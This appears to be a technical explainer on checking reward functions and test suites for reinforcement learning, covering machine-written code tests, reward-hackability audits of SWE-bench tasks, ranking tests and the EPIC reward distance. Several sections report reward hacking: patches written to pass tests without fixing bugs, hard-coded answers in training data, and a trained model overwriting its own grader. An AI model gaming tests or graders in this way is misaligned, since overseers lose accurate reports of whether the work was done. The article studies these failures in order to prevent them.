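With the best test-writing model, Themis produced enough tests for 95% of the problems, and these caught 93% of the faulty solutions. This was better than the original dataset, in which about 4,000 problems had five tests or fewer. However, models wrote the faulty solutions on request, so the 93% may not apply to the mistakes a model makes during training. Also, if the reference solution has an error, its wrong outputs become expected answers. If a problem has several correct outputs, comparing each answer with the reference's output will reject correct answers that differ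 from it.

### From two programs to more than a hundred

The two-sided check covers one correct program and one faulty one, but training produces many of each. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well machine-written tests handle this variety. The researchers collected 619 software repair tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 *patches* (proposed code changes) from coding agents. On average, each task's official tests classified 45 patches as correct and 89 as incorrect.

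Twelve combinations of model and agent software then wrote tests for the tasks. The table gives the results for four of these combinations. The last column is the share of tasks on which a suite passed the fail-to-pass check and classified every patch correctly.

| Model | Fail-to-pass | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
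| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The 9.2% is the best result of any configuration, although its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance. The measure is also very strict, since a suite with a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, would get all 134 right only about 26% of the time. Lu and colleagues had removed tasks that most of their test writers found easy, so the rates would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of tasks.

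The acceptance rates are more worrying for training, because GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches. A model trained on these tests would often get no reward for a correct patch. The fail-to-pass check cannot detect this problem because it runs the tests on only one correct patch.

One of these suites tested fixes for a bug that stopped the Caddy web server from starting when a setting listed several network addresses. The tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution, but they accepted only 49% of the correct patches and rejected 66% of the incorrect ones. Unlike the official tests, they ignored the order of the addresses and required an error when the setting was empty. The bug report mentions neither point, so a machine-written test is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with an official label.

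### Wrong patches that pass developers' tests

Tests written by people have gaps too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. The tests come from the projects' developers. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked it for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug.

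Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 127 patches, of which 25 passed the tests, covering 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was essentially the reference patch, which left 11 tasks (22.4%) whose tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well as the test suite.

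When Rajan withheld the reference patch from Sonnet 5.5, the rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of the "wrong" patches that passed were copies of the reference. The shortest patch that passes a test is often the real repair, though the model may also have memorised some repairs from this public benchmark. Counting every passing patch as an exploit would have treated these correct repairs as evidence of bad tests.

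Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but Sonnet 5.5 still found exploitable gaps in the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

### Different from the reference, but not always wrong

To compare two patches, Rajan had a model write a short program that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counts as different if any of its results differ from the reference's. But a correct patch may still differ from the reference by returning items in a different order, wording a message differently, or handling a case that the bug report doesn't mention.

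If only differences on inputs that the bug report describes are counted, the rates fall from 22.4% to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and from 57.8% to 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. An individual reading of Sonnet 4's patches found that clear exploits had been accepted in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). The comparison can also undercount, since a dozen inputs may not expose a real difference.

Rajan applied the same method to patches that had already served as training data. A project called SWE-smith had released 5,016 records of an agent's work, each selected because its patch passed the tests, and its developers had used them to train a coding model. Rajan compared 873 patches that differed in their text from the reference:

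| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input the task describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong, according to at least one of two reviewers | 92 | 10.5% |
| Wrong, according to the first reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |
| Wrong, according to both reviewers | 56 | 6.4% |

Nine tenths of the patches that differed were therefore not clearly wrong. The first reviewer judged 91 of the 169 harmless, and 15 of those followed the written task more closely than the reference did. Some of the wrong patches checked for the tested input and returned a hard-coded answer, while others left out part of the required behaviour.

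In R2E-Gym, a second training set, 16.7% of the compared patches differed on a described input, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong. All the reviewers were language models, so no person has confirmed these labels.

### When a model repairs the tests

Rajan also tried to close the gaps by having Sonnet 4 write new tests for 11 of the SWE-bench tasks. Each test had to pass on the reference patch and fail on an exploit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. If one of those 65 were added to the suite, even the reference patch would earn no reward.

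Rajan examined six such tests from another run and found a specific bug in each. One asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour, and another passed the same argument twice. But a failure is not necessarily the test writer's fault. On three of the 11 tasks, the original exploits were copies of the reference patch, so no test could pass on one and fail on the other.

Some systems ask a language model to judge whether a new test blocks an exploit. Over four runs, Rajan's judge answered yes 92 times, and running the tests could settle 61 of these verdicts:

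| Result of running the test | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Passes on the reference and fails on the exploit, so the judge was right | 31 |
| Fails on the reference | 14 |
| Passes on both, so it blocks nothing | 16 |

The judge was wrong in 30 of 61 verdicts, many times because the test failed on the reference and many times because it passed on both patches. Discarding tests that failed on the reference removed the first kind of error, but 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were wrong, all because the test passed on both patches. In the run without this filter, the judge counted seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

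The first version of the audit relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. The November version replaces the judge's verdict with a run on the exploit. The sample is small and all the models come from one family, so the exact error rates may not carry over to other systems. But a run on each patch gives direct evidence and takes few resources, so there is rarely a reason to use a judge's prediction instead. With this check, a later version of the pipeline produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

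Test results are informative only if the tests ran on the intended code. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest without warning and tested the result. A test could then appear to block an exploit that was not fully in place. The corrected script stops with an error if any part of the patch does not apply.

### Whether leaky tests harm training

A gap in the tests may do little harm if training does not exploit it. In Zhang's experiment, replacing about three leaky tests per task with about 105 made a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. Zhang *preregistered* the experiment, fixing the main analysis and a 1.5-point margin before seeing the data. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half that margin.

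The leaky tests inflated the measured reward by 8.4 points during training. Zhang then examined all 2,821 answers from one model family that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests in the larger suite, inputs that the task did not allow, or time limits.

The harm may have been so small because of the training algorithm, GRPO, which was also used in the grade-school mathematics experiment. GRPO compares several answers to the same task and equally reinforces a right answer and a wrong one (a false positive) if both pass. Only false positives are reinforced if every passing answer in a group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one passing answer. Before training, the models already made most of the same recurring mistakes, and longer runs of 800 steps showed no growth in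 the share of false positives. For one of the two model families in those runs, though, a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected.

Other studies found much greater harm. Gupta and Joshi explain the contrast by the structure of the errors. Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward is then $1-\rho^-$ for right answers and $\rho^+$ for wrong ones, a difference of

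$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ .$$

If the errors are random, theory predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to $J$ and that learning moves in the wrong direction only when $J$ is negative. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests in SWEPatchTest accepted 50.2% of correct patches and at most 11.4% of incorrect ones, so $J$ was at least 0.39 on average. Models can sometimes learn from a weaker signal. In one study in the survey, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards were reversed for 40% of questions ($J = 0.2$), and 75.9% when there were no errors. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

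Errors in test suites are systematic, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the outcome then depends on whether the model can find and repeat whatever triggers the error. In one experiment, a model learned to overwrite its own grader and did so in 99.9% of attempts, while its true success rate fell to 1.2%. Overwriting the grader works on every task, but the gaps in Zhang's tests offered no such shortcut. In the task with the most persistent errors, no two of the 55 confirmed wrong programs were the same.

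Better tests have also improved training on harder problems. Ye and colleagues report gains of 3% to 5% over a baseline on three coding benchmarks, matching the results from manually curated tests. *HARDTESTGEN* produced tests for 26,600 algorithmic problems. The share of passing programs that were correct was 11 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and models trained with the new tests wrote better code. After the Qwen Team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, its coding agent improved on two of three benchmarks and changed little on the third. Removing them changed the set of tasks as well as the tests, so closing gaps in the tests may not explain the whole gain.

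These results do not contradict Zhang's, which come from small models and short programs. Longer tasks give a model more possible shortcuts. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model and most were about mathematics. None examined how grader errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

Public leaderboards give some indication of what current agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, with the reference solutions. Model reviewers confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong, but the true number may be higher because the comparison could miss faults. On the same benchmark, a model asked to pass the tests without solving the task had succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%).

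## Testing whether the reward ranks known behaviour correctly

A functional test needs a correct score, which a shaping reward usually doesn't have. But people who know a task can often tell which of two attempts is better without scoring either. In a *ranking test*, the tester collects trajectories that people can already put in order and calculates each one's return under the reward function. If a worse trajectory has a higher return than a better one, the function rewards the wrong behaviour. Once the trajectories exist, the test takes seconds because it doesn't train a new policy.

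Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crash with a parked car is a ranking test with two trajectories. Larger sets can expose more faults.

### Four attempts at DoorKey

Suppose an agent picks up the key on step 10, opens the door on step 18 and reaches the goal on step 30, making 20 forward moves along the way. Its built-in reward, given the 640-step limit, is about 0.958. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the faulty DoorKey function gives the whole trajectory a return of

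$$\underbrace{0.99^{29}\times 0.958}_{\text{goal}} + \underbrace{0.99^{9}\times 0.2}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{0.99^{17}\times 0.2}_{\text{door}} + \underbrace{0.34}_{\text{forward moves}} \approx 1.41.$$

An agent that pushes against a wall for all 640 steps gets about 2.00, because the forward bonus has almost reached its limit by then. The function therefore ranks a useless attempt above a good one. A faster solution would still score lower, since even the direct 18-step one illustrated in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) earns less than 1.55. According to Farama, an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so success also stops the agent from earning more of the forward bonus.

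The table adds two more failures and shows how the returns change with other reward functions.

| Trajectory | Built-in reward only | Faulty function | Without the forward bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve: reaches the goal in 30 steps | 0.72 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Quit: opens the door on step 18, then turns on the spot | 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Spin: turns on the spot throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push: pushes against a wall throughout | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

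### CARD: a ranking test before each training run

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* describes CARD, a system that uses a ranking test to decide whether a revised reward function is worth training on. A training run took between half an hour and about four hours on its 12 robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or lifting a cube, so the test saves considerable time when it rules out a bad reward function.

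CARD has no trajectories at the start, so the first reward function goes straight to training. CARD then runs the trained policy, collects 100 trajectories and separates the successes from the failures. When the generator revises the function, CARD recalculates the rewards on the stored trajectories. Ideally, every success should have a higher average reward per step than every failure:

$$\min_{\tau\,\in\,\text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

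Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in the trajectory. In practice, CARD accepts the function if successes rank above failures more than 80% of the time.

If the function passes, CARD trains a policy on it, stores the new trajectories and sends the training results to the generator. If it fails, CARD skips training and instead sends the generator the share of correct rankings and the rewards at sampled steps of one successful and one failed trajectory.

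#### A failed test on lifting a cube

The paper prints this feedback for a task in which a robot arm must lift a cube. The generator's second reward function gave a successful 104-step trajectory a return of −170.1 and a failed 200-step trajectory −33.4. The generator attributed this to heavy penalties and a lifting reward that came too late. It halved the penalties for distance from the cube and for large movements, and raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10. The returns became −85.0 and −15.4, so the failed trajectory still ranked higher.

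These figures suggest a problem the generator missed. The successful trajectory's return halved exactly, to all 14 decimal places in the log. Since the generator had halved only the penalties, the rewards for grasping and lifting must have been zero at every step of a trajectory that supposedly lifted the cube. Either the success label or the recalculation of the rewards was probably wrong. The generator then adjusted the weights again, which could not fix either error. A tester should check the individual reward terms on a few trajectories before trusting the ranking.

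#### What the ablations measure

CARD gives its generator three kinds of feedback, including feedback from failed ranking tests. Removing any one kind lowered performance on some of the three tasks tested, which suggests that the ranking feedback helps the generator. The paper does not report how often the test rejected a function, or what happened when rejected functions were used in training anyway, so the test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

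Another experiment varied the number of revisions. Two revisions gave the best or nearly the best performance on seven of nine tasks. A third revision improved performance on two harder tasks but made it considerably worse on two others, so further revision can make a good function worse. The ranking test might catch some of these declines, but the published pseudocode does not run it on the last revision.

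#### Why averaging can hide the fault

CARD divides each episode's return by its length because successful episodes usually end early, while failures continue and collect more reward. The paper treats this extra reward as a distortion to correct. But the learning algorithm maximises total return, so if training episodes also end at success, the agent gains by prolonging failed episodes.

The faulty DoorKey function has this problem, but it would still pass CARD's test even if the set included the wall-pushing trajectory. Solve averages 1.41/30 ≈ 0.047 per step, while Push averages 2.00/640 ≈ 0.003. Without the discount, the averages are 0.059 and 0.02, so Solve still has the higher average.

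Averaging can also make the test reject a sound function. Suppose a reward function gives the agent −1 per step until it reaches the goal. The total discounted return is −26 for Solve and −100 for Push, which is the right order. The per-step averages are −0.87 and −0.16, so Push, the failure, ranks higher. Without discounting, both average −1 and they tie.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

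CARD's test uses only two categories, success and failure. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that can use a full ranking, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It compares a person's preferences with the order of the total returns, calculated with the discount factor that training will use. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

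$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Pairs tied in both do not count. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for complete agreement. The person does not have to compare every pair.

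For DoorKey, a person might put Solve first and Quit second, then tie Spin and Push because both are useless. The four trajectories form six pairs:

| Pair | Person | Faulty function | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve and Quit | Solve | Solve | $P$ |
| Solve and Spin | Solve | Solve | $P$ |
| Solve and Push | Solve | Push | $Q$ |
| Quit and Spin | Quit | Quit | $P$ |
| Quit and Push | Quit | Push | $Q$ |
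| Spin and Push | Tie | Push | $Y_0$ |

The coefficient is therefore

$$\sigma = \frac{3-2}{\sqrt{(3+2+0)(3+2+1)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.18.$$

Without the forward bonus, the function gets a perfect score of 1. The built-in reward gets 0.77, because it gives 0 to both Quit and Spin although the person prefers Quit. A function that always returned 0 would have no score, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

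These scores depend on what the tester asks the person to judge. If only reaching the goal matters, all three failures should tie. The built-in reward would then score 1, and the function without the forward bonus would drop to 0.77 because it gives credit for opening the door. For a shaping reward, the person should therefore rank partial progress as well as success.

The coefficient can also compare gambles, so it can take into account the attitude to risk that an indifference point measures. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs formed by these four options, which gives a score of 0.67.

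#### Changes that should not affect the score

A reward function's score should not change when the function is altered in a way that leaves the best policy the same. Potential-based shaping, which adds terms that cancel along a trajectory, is one such change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks with no final step, this shaping does not affect the coefficient as long as each pair of trajectories has the same distribution of starting states.

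The condition matters because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state, $\Phi(s_0)$, from the return. Suppose two trajectories have returns of 0.7 and 0.6, and their starting states have potentials of 0.3 and 0.1. After shaping, the returns are 0.4 and 0.5, so their order reverses. DoorKey moves the key, the door and the agent between episodes, so a tester should compare attempts at the same layout.

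Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the score unchanged when tasks never end. In DoorKey, however, an extra 0.02 per step would give the agent an incentive to avoid the goal.

The coefficient therefore does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from. Potential-based shaping can make a nearly unlearnable task easy to learn without changing the coefficient.

### Whether the score helps people choose and tune rewards

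Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a 4×4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by the metric, though the ranking was presented as an expert's. They then chose between two reward functions at a time, under three conditions. A choice counted as correct if policies trained on the chosen function did better on the metric.

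| Information given | Correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

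In 11 of the 12 pairs, the choice was between a workable reward and a useless one. Policies trained on the workable reward averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while those trained on the useless one averaged fewer than two. Each useless function has a positive second weight, which appears to reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent could collect that reward indefinitely by staying near the water, much as the DoorKey agent collects its forward bonus. The study is good evidence that the coefficient exposes such faults, but it does not test whether the coefficient can distinguish between two fairly good rewards.

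#### Tuning a reward from scratch

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. An expert had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return of every trajectory. Six participants also saw the coefficient.

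Policies trained on the final rewards from the group with the coefficient touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group (one-sided p = 0.042). The groups were very small, and the 20% average has a standard error of 20 points. With five people in that group, this means one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. Both groups could see which trajectories the reward ranked wrongly, so the benefit seems to come from having a single number to improve.

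Tuning was still slow. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Tuning this much against one set of comparisons can overfit the weights to them, so it would be safer to hold out some pairs for a final check. The same applies when a language model revises its code after each failed test.

#### Learning the reward from the comparisons

The same paper removes the manual tuning by training a reward function to maximise the coefficient. An algorithm cannot do this directly, because the score jumps when a pair changes order and is flat everywhere else. *Soft-TAC* replaces it with a smooth version:

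$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ and −1 if they prefer $\tau_2$. As $\alpha$ grows, each correctly ranked pair contributes almost 1 and each wrongly ranked pair almost −1. Because the function flattens out, a pair that the reward ranks wrongly by a large margin has little influence on further training, which is useful if the person mislabelled the pair.

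Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy, the usual method, in which badly misranked pairs keep a strong influence. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to learn how much to reward progress along the track. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0 and cross-entropy gave 0.5. The agent trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for the cross-entropy weight and 276.0 for the default reward.

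In three simpler environments, the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. Policies trained on the learned rewards also did much worse than those trained on the environments' default rewards. In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC's policies reached the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained on the default reward. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, Soft-TAC's policies scored 1,011 and the default reward's policies 2,540, even though the learned reward was trained on an average of 5,700 comparisons per person. Noisy human ratings may explain part of this gap, but comparisons also don't constrain the reward for behaviour outside the compared trajectories.

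### Behaviour outside the sample

Without Push, the faulty DoorKey function ranks the other three trajectories perfectly, and its coefficient rises from 0.18 to 1, matching that of the function without the forward bonus. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with noise-free preferences and in the limit of large $\alpha$, all reward functions that agree with every comparison are equally good under Soft-TAC. With these three trajectories, both the sound function and the faulty one would be among them.

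Any sample that leaves out some possible behaviour has the same problem. Suppose none of the trajectories contains the drop action (number 4). A generator could add a bonus of 10 for every drop without changing any return in the sample. The coefficient would stay at 1, but the best strategy would be to repeat the drop action until the episode ended. A coefficient of 1 therefore establishes only that the function orders the sampled trajectories correctly.

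Adding more trajectories from the same source may not improve the test. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared the scores with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100, so even 12 trajectories gave a reasonable estimate of the result for 1,200. However, according to an appendix, the trajectories came from agents partly trained on the evaluation metric. If none of those agents had learned to exploit a faulty reward, a larger sample of their behaviour would be unlikely to include such an exploit.

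Random behaviour is a poor substitute in DoorKey. An agent that chooses among the seven actions at random moves forward about once in seven steps and earns about 0.29 from the bonus, so the faulty function correctly ranks it far below Solve. A random agent has effectively no chance of pushing forward for a whole episode, so even millions of random trajectories would not reveal the fault.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories, such as those from agents trained on different rewards or from human demonstrations. Simple scripts can add behaviour that no sensible agent would show. Seven scripts that each repeat one action until the episode ends would include Push. Loops of several actions are also worth adding, but not every loop exposes the fault. An agent that alternates forward moves with turns earns about 1.0 from the faulty function, less than Solve, while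 one that makes three forward moves between turns earns about 1.5, more than Solve.

Testing for other faults requires other trajectories. Wang and colleagues include a generated DoorKey reward function that gives 0.01 for each step on which the agent holds the key and has not yet opened the door. None of the seven scripts would earn that bonus repeatedly unless the agent already had the key. Testing the bonus requires a trajectory in which the agent picks up the key and then waits.

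A repair can also leave a fault that appears only in trajectories outside the sample. Suppose a failed ranking test leads the generator to halve DoorKey's forward bonus to 0.01. Push now earns 1.00 and Solve earns 1.24, so the success ranks above all three failures. But an agent that opens the door on step 18 and then pushes against a wall earns 1.29, more than Solve. A test that checks only whether successes outrank failures would pass the repaired function unless someone had added this trajectory.

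## Comparing a generated reward with a trusted one

A ranking test covers only the trajectories that someone thought to include. If the tester has a *reference reward*, a reward function that is already trusted, they can compare the generated reward with it directly, without training a policy. Comparing the raw numbers does not work, because two reward functions can return very different numbers and still have the same best policy.

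### Different numbers, same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by 2 doubles every return, so the order of the policies stays the same. Any other positive factor also preserves the order.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved. One way to see why is to add up the shaping along a trajectory, where almost every term cancels. Over $T$ steps, the shaping adds

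$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and later terms cancel the same way, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every trajectory from the same starting state gets this amount, so no policy gains an advantage. If the task has a final state, the designer must set $\Phi$ to 0 there.

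Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in at least one task.

### The forward bonus as a potential

DoorKey's forward bonus is not potential-based. When an agent faces a wall, trying to move forward and choosing "done", which has no effect here, both lead to the same next state. Potential-based shaping would therefore add the same amount for each action, but the bonus adds 0.02 for trying to move forward and nothing for "done".

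To turn the bonus into a potential, the designer has to reward progress instead of the action. Let $d(s)$ be the number of forward moves still needed on the shortest route through the key, the door and the goal, and let $\Phi(s) = -0.02\,d(s)$. In a layout that needs 20 forward moves, a first move in the right direction earns

$$0.99\times(-0.38)-(-0.40)\approx 0.024,$$

and a move in the wrong direction costs about 0.016. The table shows the returns of the four trajectories from the ranking test, leaving out the key and door bonuses.

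| Trajectory | Built-in reward | With the plain forward bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Quit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Spin | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Push | 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The potential adds 0.40 to every trajectory, so Solve still leads by 0.72. The new function is harder to write because calculating $d(s)$ requires the layout of the grid.

It would also fail one of the functional tests. Pushing against the wall at the start earns $(1-0.99)\times 0.40 = 0.004$ per step, while the test requires exactly 0. This failure would be a false alarm, because these small rewards can never add up to more than the 0.40 that every other trajectory gets.

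The key and door bonuses are not potentials either. Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory has the higher return.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores scaling and potential-based shaping. It has two steps.

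The first step replaces each reward function with a standard version that contains no shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

$S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions that the tester draws independently at random, so $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, it lowers this average by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels the change due to the state where the move ends, and the last term removes any constant.

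The second step takes the standard versions of both functions and calculates their correlation $\rho$ over a sample of transitions. A transition is one step from a state to the next. The *Pearson distance* is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Unrelated rewards are at a distance of about 0.71, not 1.

A world with two squares, X and Y, is small enough to work through by hand. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, and let the reward depend only on where a move starts and ends. $R_1$ gives 1 for crossing from X to Y. $R_2$ is twice $R_1$ plus shaping with $\Phi(X)=0$ and $\Phi(Y)=4$. $R_3$ gives 1 for staying on X.

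| Transition | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ | $C(R_1)$ | $C(R_2)$ | $C(R_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.375 | −0.75 | 0.625 |
| X to Y | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.625 |
| Y to X | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

For example, under $R_1$ the average reward is 0.5 for leaving X, 0 for leaving Y and 0.25 overall. The standard value for crossing from X to Y is therefore $1 + 0.5\times 0 - 0.5 - 0.5\times 0.25 = 0.375$.

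$C(R_2)$ is exactly twice $C(R_1)$, so their correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Without the first step, the distance would have been 0.25. $R_1$ and $R_3$ are 0.97 apart.

### What a small distance guarantees

*Regret* is the trusted return that the user loses by training on the other reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that if $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

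$$G_A(\pi_A^*) - G_A(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$G_A$ is the return under $R_A$, and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of its rewards. $K$ measures how well the sample covers the transitions the two policies make. For every transition, $K$ times its share of the sample must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. If either policy makes a transition that the sample lacks, no $K$ is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

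The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and policies that are exactly optimal. The bound can also be very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is at least 1,600.

The DoorKey function shows how little a small distance can mean. Take the built-in reward as the reference, and compare it with the same reward plus the plain forward bonus. To keep the calculation simple, fix the reward for reaching the goal at 0.958. The first step of EPIC then changes both functions only by constants, so the correlation depends entirely on the sample:

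| Sample of transitions | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| The Solve trajectory | 0.03 |
| Solve and Push together | 0.03 |
| Random actions, reaching the goal once in 100,000 steps | 0.55 |

On the Solve trajectory, the faulty function looks almost identical to the reference. Adding all 640 steps of Push, the trajectory that exposed the fault in the ranking test, hardly changes the distance. Almost every action in that sample is a forward move, so the bonus is nearly constant, and adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the correlation. EPIC also compares rewards one transition at a time, so a single reward of 0.958 outweighs a bonus of 0.02, even though 640 such bonuses add up to more than the goal reward in the return.

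Ignoring constants is correct for tasks that never end, which is what the theory assumes, but not for DoorKey, which ends at the goal. A tester can correct for this by adding to the sample a final state in which the agent stays forever and earns nothing. EPIC also compares functions of a single transition, so the tester has to treat the function's record of whether the agent has already earned the key bonus as part of the state.

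### EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four rewards learned from data and a fifth that they designed to defeat EPIC. The fifth, called Mirage, is the true reward with a larger reward added at a spot far from the goal. They then trained policies on each reward and measured the policies' returns under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

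| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert's actions | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
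| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance separated the useful rewards from the useless ones among the four learned rewards on every sample. It also did so when the team moved the wall and trained new policies in the altered maze.

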